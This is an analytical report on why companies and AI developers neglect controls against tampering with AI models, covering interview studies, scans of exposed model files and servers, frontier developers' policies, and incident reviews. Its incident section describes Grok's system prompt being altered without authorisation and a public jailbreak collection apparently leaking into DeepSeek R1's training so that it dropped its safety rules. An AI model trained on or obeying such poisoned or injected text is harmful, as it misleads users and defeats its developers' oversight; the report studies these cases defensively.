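Bonuses can also weaken security even when a company means to reward it. McCormack and colleagues heard that bonuses often depended on company objectives such as getting systems certified, which interviewees said encouraged staff to do the minimum, or even lie, to obtain the certificate. Some auditors discussed their findings with the client before writing the official report, and two interviewees described financial pressure on auditors to approve compliance. These bonuses rewarded certificates rather than releases, so the companies were paying for security of a kind, but part of what they got was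 paperwork.

Personal liability seems to work better, at least in one case. An interviewee told Kalu and colleagues that a senior executive had to attest that the company's software was what it claimed to be, and could be sued personally if it wasn't. Software signing was a very high priority at that company. This is one employee's understanding of an executive's legal position, but it shows what can happen when the person who would bear a loss has the power to prevent it.

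### Why builders and their colleagues disagree about haste

Thirteen of McCormack's 15 interviewees described a rush to implement AI without properly considering or reducing the risks. Only nine of Lee's 35 developers said they had put off reducing risks because of time pressure, while 22 mentioned the engineering work that each control adds, 12 a loss of performance, and ten competing business priorities.

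The difference may come from people's jobs. McCormack's group worked in areas such as data analysis, IT security, marketing and customer support, and included no machine-learning engineers. People who receive a finished AI product see that it came quickly, while those who built it remember the extra code, the guardrails that needed updating and the features the team had to choose between. Both may be describing the same decision, because extra engineering is only a problem for a team with too little time or too few people. If so, "haste" and "cost" partly describe the same constraint, and a survey that lists them as separate answers will split one cause in two.

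The developers in Lee's study also had a problem that more time wouldn't solve. Many of their controls restricted what an agent could do, which made it less useful. The access limits that would contain a backdoored model have the same drawback. Signatures, hashes and logs don't limit what a model can do, so this trade-off is a poor reason to go without them.

A few people blame executives. One of the 14 developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of how people use AI coding tools, complained that many executives were pushing AI hard without understanding its vulnerabilities. Another participant was satisfied with code written during the study but would not have accepted it at work, so such sessions may make developers look more careless than they are.

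Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to change habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 201 developers, 73% of whom knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving coding agents. Those developers were no more careful than the others when approving an agent's actions, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers.

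Two-person approval could have the same problem if the second person has to click "approve" forty times a day. The rule would probably work better if it covered only a few important changes, such as releasing a model.

### Controls that staff go around

Staff can also adopt AI faster than their employers do. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people, mostly executives and senior managers, at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. These organisations work under strict security laws and adopt AI cautiously. At all but one, interviewees said staff used AI tools the organisation had not approved. The exception had blocked such tools early on.

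The interviewees mostly saw using public AI tools as a practical way to get their work done. The tools saved time on reports and emails and were cheap or free, while approved ones arrived late because they cost money and budgets ran in four- or five-year cycles. Old systems also contributed. Some internal databases dated from the 1980s, and staff who couldn't easily combine data inside the organisation looked for outside tools that could.

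Leaks of company information were the most commonly reported problem, but integrity also suffers. An unapproved model can alter a document without leaving a record of which model did it. Suppliers also switched on AI features in software the organisation had already approved, and some administrators installed tools without asking. Both were unauthorised changes to working systems, though nobody in the study described them as malicious. Interviewees reported no major incidents and no unapproved AI agents, though senior staff may not see everything their employees do.

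Surveys of missing controls would miss much of this, and may make companies look better protected than they are. An organisation with a formal AI policy counts as having one even if nobody follows it, and a company that signs its software counts as using signatures even if nobody checks them.

Many of the Australian interviewees doubted that blocking tools would work, because staff could use their own phones, where the organisation could not monitor them. They preferred to supply an approved tool first and restrict the others later. Integrity controls could also make the approved option the easy one. Most of the people Kalu and colleagues interviewed worked in organisations that built and signed software automatically, so developers had no extra step to skip.

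The Australian organisations disagreed about how to handle AI tools in general, but they all blocked one product, the Chinese AI system DeepSeek, after government advice. So they were able to act together when an outside authority named a specific risk.

### What buyers ask for

Customers sometimes ask for protection. One IBM developer told Lee and colleagues that clients always worried about personal details reaching outside tools. Another said clients in regulated or high-stakes work needed a record of every step an agent took. Those requests give a developer a business reason to protect secrets and keep logs.

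Signing attracts less interest. One interviewee in the Kalu study, whose firm had signed its software packages from the start, knew of no customer who verified the signatures. This doesn't fit the used-car explanation very well, because anyone with the right tool can check a signature. These customers apparently didn't, perhaps because they thought tampering unlikely or because nobody on their side was responsible for checking either.

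The people who want information about an AI tool sometimes aren't the ones who choose it. For *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) interviewed four bank employees and two consultants in early 2025 about AI tools that help banks track attackers. One interviewee complained that nobody told staff when a tool had last been retrained or how anyone measured its performance. Procurement often decided which tools a bank had, and suppliers bundled AI features with products the bank already used.

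The same interviewees said that people who understood both security and machine learning were extremely hard to hire, which left banks dependent on suppliers. This is evidence that the skills shortage is real. But a bank doesn't need a specialist to ask when a model was last retrained, or to require in a contract that the supplier announce each new version.

These banks weren't in much of a hurry to adopt AI features. They tested them but mostly kept them out of daily work, partly because auditors wouldn't accept conclusions that staff couldn't explain. Six interviews are too few to show that banks in general behave this way, but they help explain the large share of American security leaders who told Cognizant they had paused an AI project. In a regulated industry, somebody has to justify the system afterwards, and that can slow a launch more than a warning from the security team.

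### Testimony from frontier developers

Much of the public testimony about frontier developers comes from people who have left them. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders over its priorities, and quotes his public statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Decoder, Leike wanted OpenAI to put more of its capacity into preparing and securing its next generations of AI, and said that his team had sometimes had to fight for computing power.

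According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to that team. The company dissolved the team almost as soon as its two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left. The Decoder concluded that OpenAI had apparently not kept its pledge.

The case is useful because a skills shortage and legacy systems explain so little of it. The team had leading specialists and worked on new technology, but it lacked computing power, which the company also needed for its products. The team's task was to keep future AI under human control, so its treatment is only indirect evidence about protection against tampering. But research into hidden behaviour in finished models also needs computing power, and would presumably have to compete with products for it.

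Lawfare's commentary took the episode to mean that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI's leaders could also have taken the risk seriously but judged that products were more urgent or that other teams could do the work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but his reply didn't mention computing power.

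OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the same team, in April 2024. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo warning that the company's defences against theft by foreign agents were badly inadequate. He said that he received a warning after sharing it with board members, and that OpenAI later gave the memo as a major reason for his dismissal. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

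Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If Aschenbrenner's is accurate, he took responsibility for the risk by raising it with the board and suffered for it, and colleagues who noticed would have had good reason to keep quiet. If OpenAI's is accurate, the two sides disagreed about how much security was enough. The memo was about theft, but a spy who can copy a model's weights may also be able to alter them, so weak defences against theft would also worry anyone concerned about tampering.

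Both statements concern only OpenAI and are more than two years old, so they are not evidence of how the company protects its models in 2026. Employees who were satisfied with the security they saw also had much less reason to talk about it publicly.

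## Which controls can be seen from outside

Outsiders can check for some integrity controls without asking the company. A signature sits beside the file it covers, and a server without a password accepts requests from anyone. Counting these cases avoids the flattering answers and faulty memories that weaken surveys and interviews. But the counts cover public files and open servers, many of which belong to volunteers or hobbyists, not companies.

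### Model files that can run code

Many AI models come in Python's pickle file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer carries out as it loads the file. An attacker who alters the file can add their own command and take over the computer. Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only data, so the file can't run code as it loads, though an attacker can still change the weights or plant a backdoor.

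The newest count, in *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (pages that hold a model's files) dated between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The researchers looked for 13 file types that can contain pickle and identified most of the pickle files from Hugging Face's own scan results. They tested files without a scan result themselves, in some cases by loading them on an isolated system. They found pickle files in 929 repositories, or 9.3%. Publishers of these repositories included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular pickle model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

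The 9.3% measures how common a risky format is, not how often anyone abuses it. Hugging Face's scanner labelled only 21 of the files "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution". The figure also overstates how many publishers depend on pickle, because publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often keep the old file beside the new one, as *PickleBall* (2025) points out.

Older models probably look worse. According to figures that *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites, monthly downloads of pickle repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Some of that rise must reflect the growth of the whole site, but it still suggests that companies keep loading old models, a small example of a legacy system, long after most new ones have moved to a safer format.

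*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) gives a much worse figure. Its collection has about two million models, and only 6.6% of those that came with weights used Safetensors. This is hard to reconcile with Safetensors having been the site's default since 2023. The collection includes huge numbers of models that almost nobody downloads, so the count by Qin and colleagues is a better guide to what companies use.

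Publishers sometimes leave a model in pickle format even after someone else has converted it. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a model to Safetensors and sends the owner the result to accept. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not accepted 83.5% of these offers. Some owners had probably abandoned their models, and a few models may not work in the new format. But a lack of skill or a tight deadline doesn't explain very well why someone wouldn't accept a finished conversion.

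### Signatures and provenance records

Nobody seems to have published a recent count of signed model files, so the share of public models with a signature in 2026 is unknown. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered Hugging Face and three sites for ordinary software. It found that a site's rules affected signing more than news of attacks did. Publishers signed more where the site required it, and those who had started tended to continue.

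More recent figures for ordinary software point the same way. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) scanned 5.87 billion public code changes and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, examined packages on five public sites, including Maven Central, which distributes Java software and requires a traditional signature on every file. On Maven Central, 99% of the sampled packages had one. The site also accepts the newer Sigstore signatures, the kind that the free model-signing tool produces, but doesn't require them, and only 0.1% of the sampled releases had one. Publishers who have already signed the old way have little reason to sign again, but the contrast still shows that few add a signature when it is optional.

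Provenance records, which show where and how a package was built, are also uncommon. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) looked at the latest release of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, the main sites for JavaScript, Python, Rust and Ruby. Between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had a record, depending on the site.

Santos-Grueiro reports far higher shares, 43% on npm and 40% on PyPI. That sample includes only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and counts a package if any of its releases had a record. Active projects often publish through automated systems that can create the record. The low figures cover everything on the sites, including abandoned packages, so the higher ones are closer to what a company would find in maintained software.

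A provenance record should help an outsider rebuild a package from its source code and confirm that nobody altered it on the way. To test this, Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages twice, once using the record to find the right version of the source code and once guessing the version without it. Using the record raised the share of packages that matched by 3.6 percentage points on PyPI and by less on npm and crates.io, but lowered it by 0.9 points on RubyGems.

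Even when the program ignored provenance records, packages that had them did between 16.5 and 39.9 points better than other packages. Projects that publish provenance evidently tend to be careful in other ways, such as building their packages consistently. A buyer could therefore treat a provenance record as a rough sign of a careful supplier, at least until careless suppliers start adding records because buyers ask for them.

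A model's provenance record is mostly what its publisher chooses to write on its page. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that publishers declared the training datasets for 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models and named the starting model for 29.6%. Only 7.7% of the models had received a "like", so these percentages mostly describe unused uploads.

Popular models aren't necessarily better documented. Liu and Tsai examined the pages of 198 popular compressed models, and only 19 stated which release of the compression program the publisher had used. Eighteen of those 19 came from two publishers whose standard page template includes that detail, so they didn't have to remember to add it for each model.

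### Why publishers leave free signing tools unused

The signing tool is free, but the publisher still has to add a step to every release and make sure users know whose signature to expect. Signing protects only downloaders who check the signature. To do that with Sigstore's tool, they have to supply the signer's expected identity and the service that confirms it, so someone who doesn't know who should have signed can't make a useful check.

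Suppose that signing costs a publisher $2,000 a year in staff time, that 10,000 companies use the model, and that checking the signature would save each of them $10 a year in expected losses. If every company checked, the signature would be worth $100,000 a year. If only 1% did, it would be worth $1,000, and even a publisher that cared about its users as much as itself could reasonably decide not to sign. The companies also have little reason to check if each must spend $50 of staff time setting up and maintaining the check to save $10.

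These invented numbers leave out the value of warnings. A company that finds a mismatch can warn everyone else, so a few users who check may protect many who don't. That makes signing worth more than $1,000, but it doesn't give any single company a stronger reason to check, since it could wait for somebody else's warning.

The evidence on checking is limited but consistent. Few of the practitioners Kalu and colleagues interviewed checked signatures on outside components. Santos-Grueiro studied a similar check in pnpm, a JavaScript package installer. Since November 2025, pnpm has had a setting that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. The setting is off by default, and a search of GitHub in September 2026 found it on in 4,516 public projects.

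Users who leave the setting off may be making a sensible choice. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with it on, 16 failed, 14 of them because of one harmless release, a security fix that its maintainers had published by hand. The setting also can't flag an attack on a package that never had stronger evidence, and only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a census of malicious npm releases had any earlier evidence to compare. A much simpler rule, refusing any release less than a day old, would have blocked 36 of 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. The rule needs no signatures, and pnpm now applies a looser version of it by default.

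Some model sites have instead tried to spare publishers the work of signing. NVIDIA signs every version of the models in its catalogue as part of publishing it. OpenSSF describes a trial on Google's site Kaggle in which authors uploaded models as usual and the site signed them in the background. In the example, signing by the site would cut the publisher's cost to almost nothing. It wouldn't help if an attacker had stolen the author's account, because the site would sign the attacker's file too. The $50 problem would also remain unless the program that downloads the model checked the signature automatically.

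### AI servers that answer strangers

An AI server that doesn't ask for a password is one of the easiest failures to see from outside. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for Ollama, a popular free program for running AI models on one's own machines. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach a server can use its models and also create, copy or delete them. An intruder could therefore replace a company's model with an altered one under the same name.

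The scans found 10,473 such servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last. They found 152,137 different internet addresses over the year, but that total is a poor measure of scale because half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer and the same server can return under a new address. News stories that quote a running total can make the problem look about ten times as large as it is on any given day.

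Few owners seem to update these servers. Xu and colleagues tracked five known security flaws and found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version later showed a fixed one. Owners who replaced a server or moved it to a new address would not count as having patched it, so the true rate is probably higher.

The exposure mostly comes from how people install the program. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine. The official package for Docker, a common way to run software on servers, opens it to the network, and many tutorials tell users to do the same. A skills shortage is a less plausible cause because setting up a firewall is routine work for an administrator, and legacy systems are less plausible because none of these systems is old. It is more likely that users copy the instructions in a hurry or don't know what they do.

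A comparable problem affects servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect AI models to outside tools and data. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two security search engines to find 28,715 candidates, then contacted each one and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of the live servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. In a random sample of these open servers, most were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

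A login does not always give much protection. The researchers tested 119 servers that used a standard login system and found at least one flaw in each.

The history of MCP resembles Anderson's "ship it on Tuesday" pattern. The first version of the standard didn't require a login for remote servers, partly because its designers mainly had local use in mind. A March 2025 revision added a login framework. More than a year later, Zhou and colleagues published a count in which two in five servers still had no login. Fixing a standard doesn't fix the servers already built on it, so releasing early and patching later worked less well here than it does for software that updates itself.

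Nobody knows how many MCP servers exist. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed only about 640 in July 2026, but cites an estimate of more than 21,000 in May from the internet-scanning firm Censys. Of the 464 servers it confirmed in one search, 193 were gone three days later. Scans can't count the AI servers behind firewalls, so these studies can't show what share of companies leave one open.

### What frontier developers promise

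Outsiders can't scan a frontier developer's training systems, so they mostly rely on what the company publishes. Anthropic is a useful case because it received the highest grade in the main outside rating of 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's strongest language on tampering is in its recommendations. It thinks that once AI can replace a developer's researchers or greatly speed up their work, even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. It specifically mentions unauthorised changes to models, but says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own.

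Anthropic's plan for that stage includes integrity controls. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and for training data and processes that conflict with the principles it has published for its models. This could catch a secret change by an authorised employee, which signing would miss. Anthropic sets out such plans in a roadmap, which it describes as containing public goals rather than hard commitments.

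Anthropic has also loosened some earlier promises. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans to require provenance records for software packages and approval by several people for access to model weights. In May 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it narrowed the security standard that it brought into force that month. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it matters more for integrity than for theft, because insiders are best placed to tamper with the private data used late in training.

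The larger change came in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy specified the protections required at each capability level and committed the company to pausing if it fell short. The new policy drops the promise to meet those standards even if competitors don't. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead.

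This is close to the race in the economic models, where each developer would accept a common rule but loses by adopting it first. The argument against going first is much stronger for a pause, or for defences against the most capable states, than for inexpensive controls. A developer that logs its training runs and requires two people to approve a release falls only slightly behind its rivals. Competition therefore doesn't justify leaving out every integrity control, and Anthropic's plan for logging doesn't depend on what competitors do.

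The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and, for five companies, answers to a questionnaire.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
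| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades are weak evidence about tampering because none of the 37 indicators is specifically about integrity. The closest ones cover internal monitoring and whistleblower protection. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff".

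Some of the reviewers' criticisms are relevant to integrity. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group, and they find it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. A secret change would be hard to stop if it was ordered by a chief executive whom nobody at the company could overrule.

### What outside counts miss

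A company can have good controls that outsiders can't see. It might download an unsigned pickle model once, test it on an isolated machine, convert it to Safetensors and compare every later copy with the approved hash. Outsiders counting downloads would see only another download of a risky file. The GitHub search for pnpm's setting covered public projects, so it missed any company that uses the setting only in private code. Frontier developers also have reasons to keep some defences secret, since a detailed description would help an attacker.

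Published controls can be equally misleading. A company can announce that two people approve every release even if the second person always clicks "approve". Anthropic plans to have an outside party review, about once a year, whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review should reveal procedures that staff ignore, but it won't cover whether the procedures work.

Both problems would shrink if outsiders could test controls instead of counting them. With a company's permission, an auditor could replace a model on one of its servers with a slightly altered copy and measure how long the company took to notice. The results might not match what companies publish about their controls.

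## What reviews of real incidents found

A review after an attack can show which control failed and sometimes why nobody had fixed it. Six incidents discovered between 2023 and 2026 have enough public information to compare. Only one, involving the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, concerns what a model learned in training. Another, at Elon Musk's company xAI, concerns a model's standing instructions. The other four are ordinary security failures. Three of them affected software or tools that companies use with AI models. The fourth, at Microsoft, had the most thorough review and involved stolen email but no AI model.

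### Changes to Grok's instructions

Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok then began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

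xAI's rules included the right control, but an employee could put a prompt into use without following it. A stronger control would make the servers reject any prompt that lacks a recorded second approval. Building this is ordinary software work, and the approvals would take reviewers little time if the prompt changes a few times a week.

Gonzales reports in eWeek that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. Monitoring is the expensive item because keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, though software could do part of the work.

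Legacy systems can't explain this failure, because Grok was less than two years old. A skills shortage is also unlikely, since xAI trains its own frontier models. Haste may have played a part, because a review that staff can skip lets them make quick fixes, but xAI has given no evidence either way. The company had three months after February to close the gap.

xAI did publish the prompts, which lets outsiders look for odd instructions, although they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. The other two promises are harder to check. In July 2025 US lawmakers were still asking xAI which checks it had put in place, in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

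xAI wrote the only inside account of the incident, and it left out a good deal. The company didn't disclose how the employee had changed the model or who it was, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. If someone senior had asked for the change, outsiders would have no way to tell.

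### Text that reached DeepSeek R1

Of the six cases, DeepSeek comes closest to a tampered model, but the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Banerjee and Aarne's account relies on *Poison in the Pipeline*, a post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Pliny is the pseudonymous researcher whose text supposedly altered the model, and keeps a public collection of jailbreaks, which are texts that get AI models to ignore their safety rules. In January 2025, R1 dropped its safety rules in response to a request that mentioned Pliny's work, with no internet connection to look anything up. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the collection.

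That is plausible, but they show only what the model produced, with no confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 might have learned about the researcher from social media or news stories. Its safety rules might also have been so weak that many other requests would have worked just as well. Trying similar requests that named nobody, or an invented person, would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

It is also debatable whether this was an attack, because the collection covered more than 25 models and people could use it whether or not any developer ever trained on it. Experts similarly disagreed about how to classify a later episode with the same researcher, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. One expert quoted there thought a model that recommended malicious software to developers would be much more worrying.

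If DeepSeek did train on the collection, it lacked a control to screen public text. Nobody can yet screen reliably for disguised poison, but a public collection of jailbreaks is hardly disguised. Excluding a source that security researchers already know takes almost no work, unlike finding every obscure source in a huge crawl. DeepSeek could also have tested the model against known jailbreaks before release, as Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator recommend to developers in general.

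Any explanation of why DeepSeek did neither, if that is what happened, is a guess. R1 was a new model built by a highly capable team, so an old design and a general lack of skill are unlikely causes. The remaining possibilities are haste, low priority, or a filter that missed the text.

### Tampered packages

AI companies build their products with thousands of free software packages that other people maintain. In 2026 attackers tampered with several packages that AI developers use. They were trying to steal passwords and keys, not models, but someone with an AI developer's keys may be able to alter its models later.

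LiteLLM is a package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two tampered versions, which stayed available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*. In a statement included in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, the maintainers said they believed the attacker had got in through Trivy, a security scanner they ran as part of their build process.

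Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made version were safe because it uses fixed versions of the packages it depends on instead of fetching new ones automatically. Using fixed versions is free, but someone has to update them deliberately.

TanStack, a set of free JavaScript libraries, had a larger incident on May 11. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The attack was part of a wave called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spread to 172 packages and 403 malicious versions within 48 hours, according to figures VentureBeat takes from the security company Mend.

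The TanStack case suggests that provenance records will not solve the problem. Every malicious version carried a valid record, because the attackers had got TanStack's own build system to produce it. The security company StepSecurity said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* that provenance confirms which system built a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". A buyer who treated a provenance record as a sign of a careful supplier would have trusted these packages more than most.

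Masiero, in *After cyberattacks*, reports that TanStack admitted it had been too careless, since GitHub had warned for years about the risky setting that the attackers used. TanStack has since removed the setting. It also plans to require an automatic security check for every proposed change and to let only core maintainers change its build instructions. These measures are mostly settings and free tools, and neither a skills shortage nor legacy systems kept TanStack from using them earlier.

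Incentives explain the neglect better. Anderson and Moore compare shared security to a city wall where each family guards one stretch, and TanStack's stretch was very long. One of its packages alone has 12.7 million downloads a week, so a few maintainers were protecting many other people's computers, and those people would bear most of any loss.

Better platform rules didn't come in time to prevent the TanStack attack either. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) had announced tighter rules for publishing packages, largely to stop thieves from using stolen access tokens. The TanStack attackers used permissions that the build system already had, without stealing a publishing token.

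### Two unprotected laptops at OpenAI

OpenAI was one of the companies that the TanStack attack reached. Its account, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), gives the clearest description of a control that arrived too late in any of these cases. After an earlier incident involving the JavaScript package Axios, OpenAI had sped up the introduction of several controls, including one that made staff computers refuse newly published packages. OpenAI was introducing that control in stages, and two employees' computers didn't have it yet.

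Malware on those two machines stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced them and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12. It found no sign that anyone had altered its software or misused the certificates.

OpenAI had already accepted the risk, chosen the control and started work, so this is a poor example of a company refusing to spend. It fits Cisco's finding that most organisations take more than six months to switch on a new control. Introducing a control in stages is generally sensible, because a faulty setting that reaches every engineer at once can stop a company's work. Whether OpenAI could have gone faster depends on what the control broke during the rollout.

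The attack also reached Mistral, the French AI developer. Mistral (2026) says the attack led to tampered versions of the packages that customers use to connect to its models. Mistral traced the tampering to one developer's device and found no effect on its own infrastructure. The tampered packages were available for less than four hours.

Waiting a day before installing new packages would have protected companies in both waves. Outsiders spotted the malicious TanStack packages within about 20 minutes, and LiteLLM's were removed within the hour. This agrees with Santos-Grueiro's finding about malicious releases in general. GitHub's automatic update tool now waits three days before proposing a new version, but proposes security fixes immediately. Getting ordinary improvements three days late makes almost no difference for most products.

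One objection to waiting is that if everybody does it, nobody will notice the attack. This worry applies to LiteLLM, where the first victims raised the alarm, but it applies less to TanStack, because security researchers check new packages whether or not they use them in a product.

### The theft from Binance

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost about $6.3 billion on October 29, 2026, in the largest theft of cryptocurrency on record. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking unit, and North Korea denied involvement. Binance's initial report traces the theft to June, when an engineer on the team that runs its wallets (the systems that hold customers' money) installed tampered software while trying to set up an AI coding tool. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed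 the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.

The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months* reports that the hackers compromised a second employee's computer in September through a fake recruitment process. On October 20, they used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, one of whom had permission to deploy software. They waited nine days, then drained the wallets over nearly four hours.

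The AI tool was a route between computers, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone altered the model behind it. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes a flaw in the tool, while Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling". Either way, a tool available to an ordinary employee could reach the machines of people who controlled billions of dollars. This looks like Choi's governance-capability gap. To tell whether haste was the reason, we would need to know when Binance gave the tool that access and who approved it.

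Requiring two people to approve new wallet software might not have helped, because the attackers controlled two wallet engineers' computers and could perhaps have supplied both approvals. The rule protects against this only if the second person approves from a device that the first person's colleagues and tools can't reach. An hourly limit on how much money could leave might have helped more, since the theft lasted almost four hours.

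A lack of skill doesn't explain the October theft well, because Binance says it stopped 57 other attacks in 2026 that it suspected were North Korean. If the theft was its only failure, it blocked 57 of 58 attacks, or about 98%. Even a team that good will probably fail eventually. If each attack independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 58 would succeed is about 69%. At that rate, limiting what an intruder can reach would help more than blocking slightly more attacks.

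Losses falling on others don't explain the missing limits either, because Binance said it would cover the theft instead of passing it on to customers. By early November it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving about $3.45 billion to cover. A control that cut the yearly chance of such a theft by one percentage point would have saved Binance an expected $35 million or so a year, counting only its own losses. If Binance could have bought one for less, it was underinvesting by any definition, probably because it had misjudged the odds or the damage.

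But the $3.45 billion figure was known only after the event. Before October, the largest known theft of this kind was the $1.5 billion hackers took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). A careful risk manager who used that as the worst case would have valued the same control at $15 million. Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system, the internal AI tools and its access controls, and has promised a review by outside firms.

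### Microsoft and the key from 2016

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest official account of a large company putting security second. The Board, a US body of government officials and private experts, gathered evidence from 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

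The intruders forged the digital passes that show a user has logged in, using a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Model signing also relies on a secret key, so anyone who steals a developer's key can publish a tampered model that passes signature checks.

Companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this in its newer system for business customers, but staff still did it by hand in the consumer system, which was designed more than 20 years earlier. After a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It also had no alert for aging keys. The 2016 key, which Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021, still worked in 2023.

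This decision fits Banerjee and Aarne's claim that market forces protect availability first, since an old key hurt nobody until someone stole it.

A second error let a key from the consumer system open business mailboxes. Customers had asked for a single service that listed the keys for both systems, and Microsoft released it before adequately updating the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart.

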